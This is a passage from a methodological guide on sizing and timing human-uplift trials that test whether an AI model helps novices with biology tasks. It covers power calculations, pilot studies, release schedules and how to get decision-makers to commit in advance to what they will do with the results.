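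*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes about 80 people per group, and detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference makes the trial nearly four times as large.

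The right trial size depends on which results are plausible. Eighty people per group are enough if the model either doubles the success rate or doesn't help at all. But if the true rise is 10 points, a trial of that size will end in each row of the table about a third of the time, so the decision will depend largely on luck. With 290 people per group, the trial will correctly place a 10-point rise below the trigger about 80% of the time, and will almost never end in the last row.

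A wrong guess about the control group's success rate can leave a study too small to detect an effect. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the control group succeeded only about a third as often as the researchers had expected. If the success rate without the model is 5%, detecting a doubling to 10% takes about 430 people per group. A pilot can catch a wrong guess early because it doesn't need the new model. If 40 people try the task with only the internet, the chance that four or fewer succeed is 95% when the true rate is 5%, but only 8% when it is 20%.

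The agreed response should also affect the size. The 5% level is a convention from science, and it is stricter than a decision about a cheap precaution requires. If the response is a filter that the developer can easily remove, the developer might accept a 20% chance of a false alarm when the model doesn't help at all. The trial can then be much smaller:

| Rise to detect, with 80% power | People per group, two-sided 5% test | People per group, one-sided 20% test |
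|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 80 | 30 |
| 20% to 30% | 290 | 105 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 155 |

A developer that would face a long pause will want the larger trial. The researchers and the decision-maker should agree on the trial's size before recruiting anyone, and the decision-maker should then accept the error rates along with the plan.

#### Getting the result in before the launch

In a passage quoted by a commenter on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic says its evidence on biology remained ambiguous partly because studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. A trial that takes eight weeks to run and six months to publish would be published after the second release even if it began on the day of the first.

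A team can save time by asking for access to the model before its release, and by setting up the laboratory, seeking ethics approval and preparing the analysis while it waits. It can also give the decision-maker the main result as soon as the analysis is finished and publish the full paper later. It should not save time by comparing new participants with a control group from an earlier year, because the two groups may differ in skill or training.

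If the trial still can't finish in time, the researchers can choose a question whose answer will remain useful after the model is replaced. A study of which laboratory steps novices fail at even with a human expert's help would inform decisions about several generations of models. A result that comes too late for a launch can still be in time for Anthropic's next Risk Report.

### When nobody has made a commitment

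A researcher without a commitment to work from can ask the decision-maker for a small one. Before collecting data, the team can write a short summary of each plausible result, with invented numbers, and send the summaries to the decision-maker, who writes under each one what they would do and by when. Everyone dates the page and keeps it with the study's registered plan.

The page isn't binding, but it makes a later change of mind visible. It also shows the team early if the study is pointless. If the decision-maker writes "launch as planned" under every summary, the team can ask what result would change that answer and redesign the study around it, or spend the money elsewhere.

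Some decision-makers will refuse to name an action, perhaps because their lawyers worry about written promises. The researchers can then ask for less, such as a place on the agenda of the next launch review and a written answer within 30 days. The trials with US city governments suggest that a place on the agenda is worth having. A company that won't publish its answers could give them to an outside evaluator, who could later check what the company did.

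If nobody at the company will agree even to that, the team can look for someone else who would act on the result. The AI Security Institute did not need a developer's permission to change its own protocols. A government office that buys AI systems could decide in advance which result would stop a purchase, and an insurer could decide which result would raise a premium.
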